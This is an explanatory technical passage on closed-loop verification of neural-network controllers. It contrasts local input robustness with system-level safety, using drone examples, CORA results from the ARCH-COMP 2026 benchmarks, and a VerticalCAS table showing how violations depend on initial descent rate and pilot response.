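A controller can pass a local check at every input and still make the system around it unsafe. Suppose a drone is e metres off its path, and at each step a controller outputs a correction f(e), which makes the new offset e + f(e). With f(e) = −2.5·e, a sensor error of 0.01 changes the correction by 0.025, so the controller passes an invariance check with δ = 0.03 at every input. But each step turns e into −1.5·e, so the drone swings further from its path each time.

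Conversely, a fragile controller can be good enough. Suppose it outputs −0.1 whenever e is above zero and 0.1 otherwise. When e is near zero, even a tiny sensor error can change the output by 0.2, so the controller fails a strict invariance check. Without sensor errors, it still brings the drone to within 0.1 metres of the path and keeps it there.

Closed-loop verification addresses this by including the physics. A tool starts with a set of possible states, bounds the controller's outputs for that set, and uses the equations of motion to bound the states that can follow. It repeats this for each time step. The system is safe for the chosen period if none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state.

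Kessler and colleagues used the tool CORA to check whether their drone would be within 2 units of its path after 20 seconds, for a range of starting heights and with every other starting value fixed. CORA proved that it would with the robustly trained controller, but could not prove it with the ordinary one. They caution that the robustly trained controller may simply have been better at following the path. Some runs took over eight hours, and letting more than one starting value vary made the bounds grow out of control.

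Tools for this problem compete every year. In 2026, four tools worked on 12 benchmarks, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). Of the 23 problems in CORA's results, it proved 14, found violations in seven and left two undecided. It took about three seconds to prove that a cruise controller with five layers of 20 units keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead suddenly slows down. For a pole balanced on a cart, its proof covers only starting ranges cut to 40% of their original width.

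One benchmark gives some evidence that local robustness helps in a control loop. It has two controllers for a robot that must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, only one of which was trained to account for uncertain inputs. CORA proved both safe, in 2.3 seconds for the robustly trained controller and 412 seconds for the other.

VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend, shows that a violation needs interpretation too. In the benchmark, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is already descending. It must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. The pilot's response to each advisory can vary, so CORA tried two cases, in which the pilot always chooses either the middle permitted acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder:

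| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

In the bottom two rows, no advisory could have prevented the violation, so not all five violations can be blamed on the networks. For example, suppose an aircraft is 129 feet above the intruder and descending at 25.5 feet per second. Even if the pilot pulls up at once with the largest acceleration in the model, about 10.7 feet per second squared, the gap is 108.9 feet after one second and 99.5 feet after two, so no controller could meet the specification from that starting point.

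The violations are not necessarily near-collisions either. The benchmark defines a near-collision as less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation, but its specification checks only the vertical distance. The simulation covers ten seconds, starting 25 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation, so they are still well apart horizontally when a violation occurs. The proofs also cover only two fixed ways of responding to the advisories, not every response a pilot could choose.
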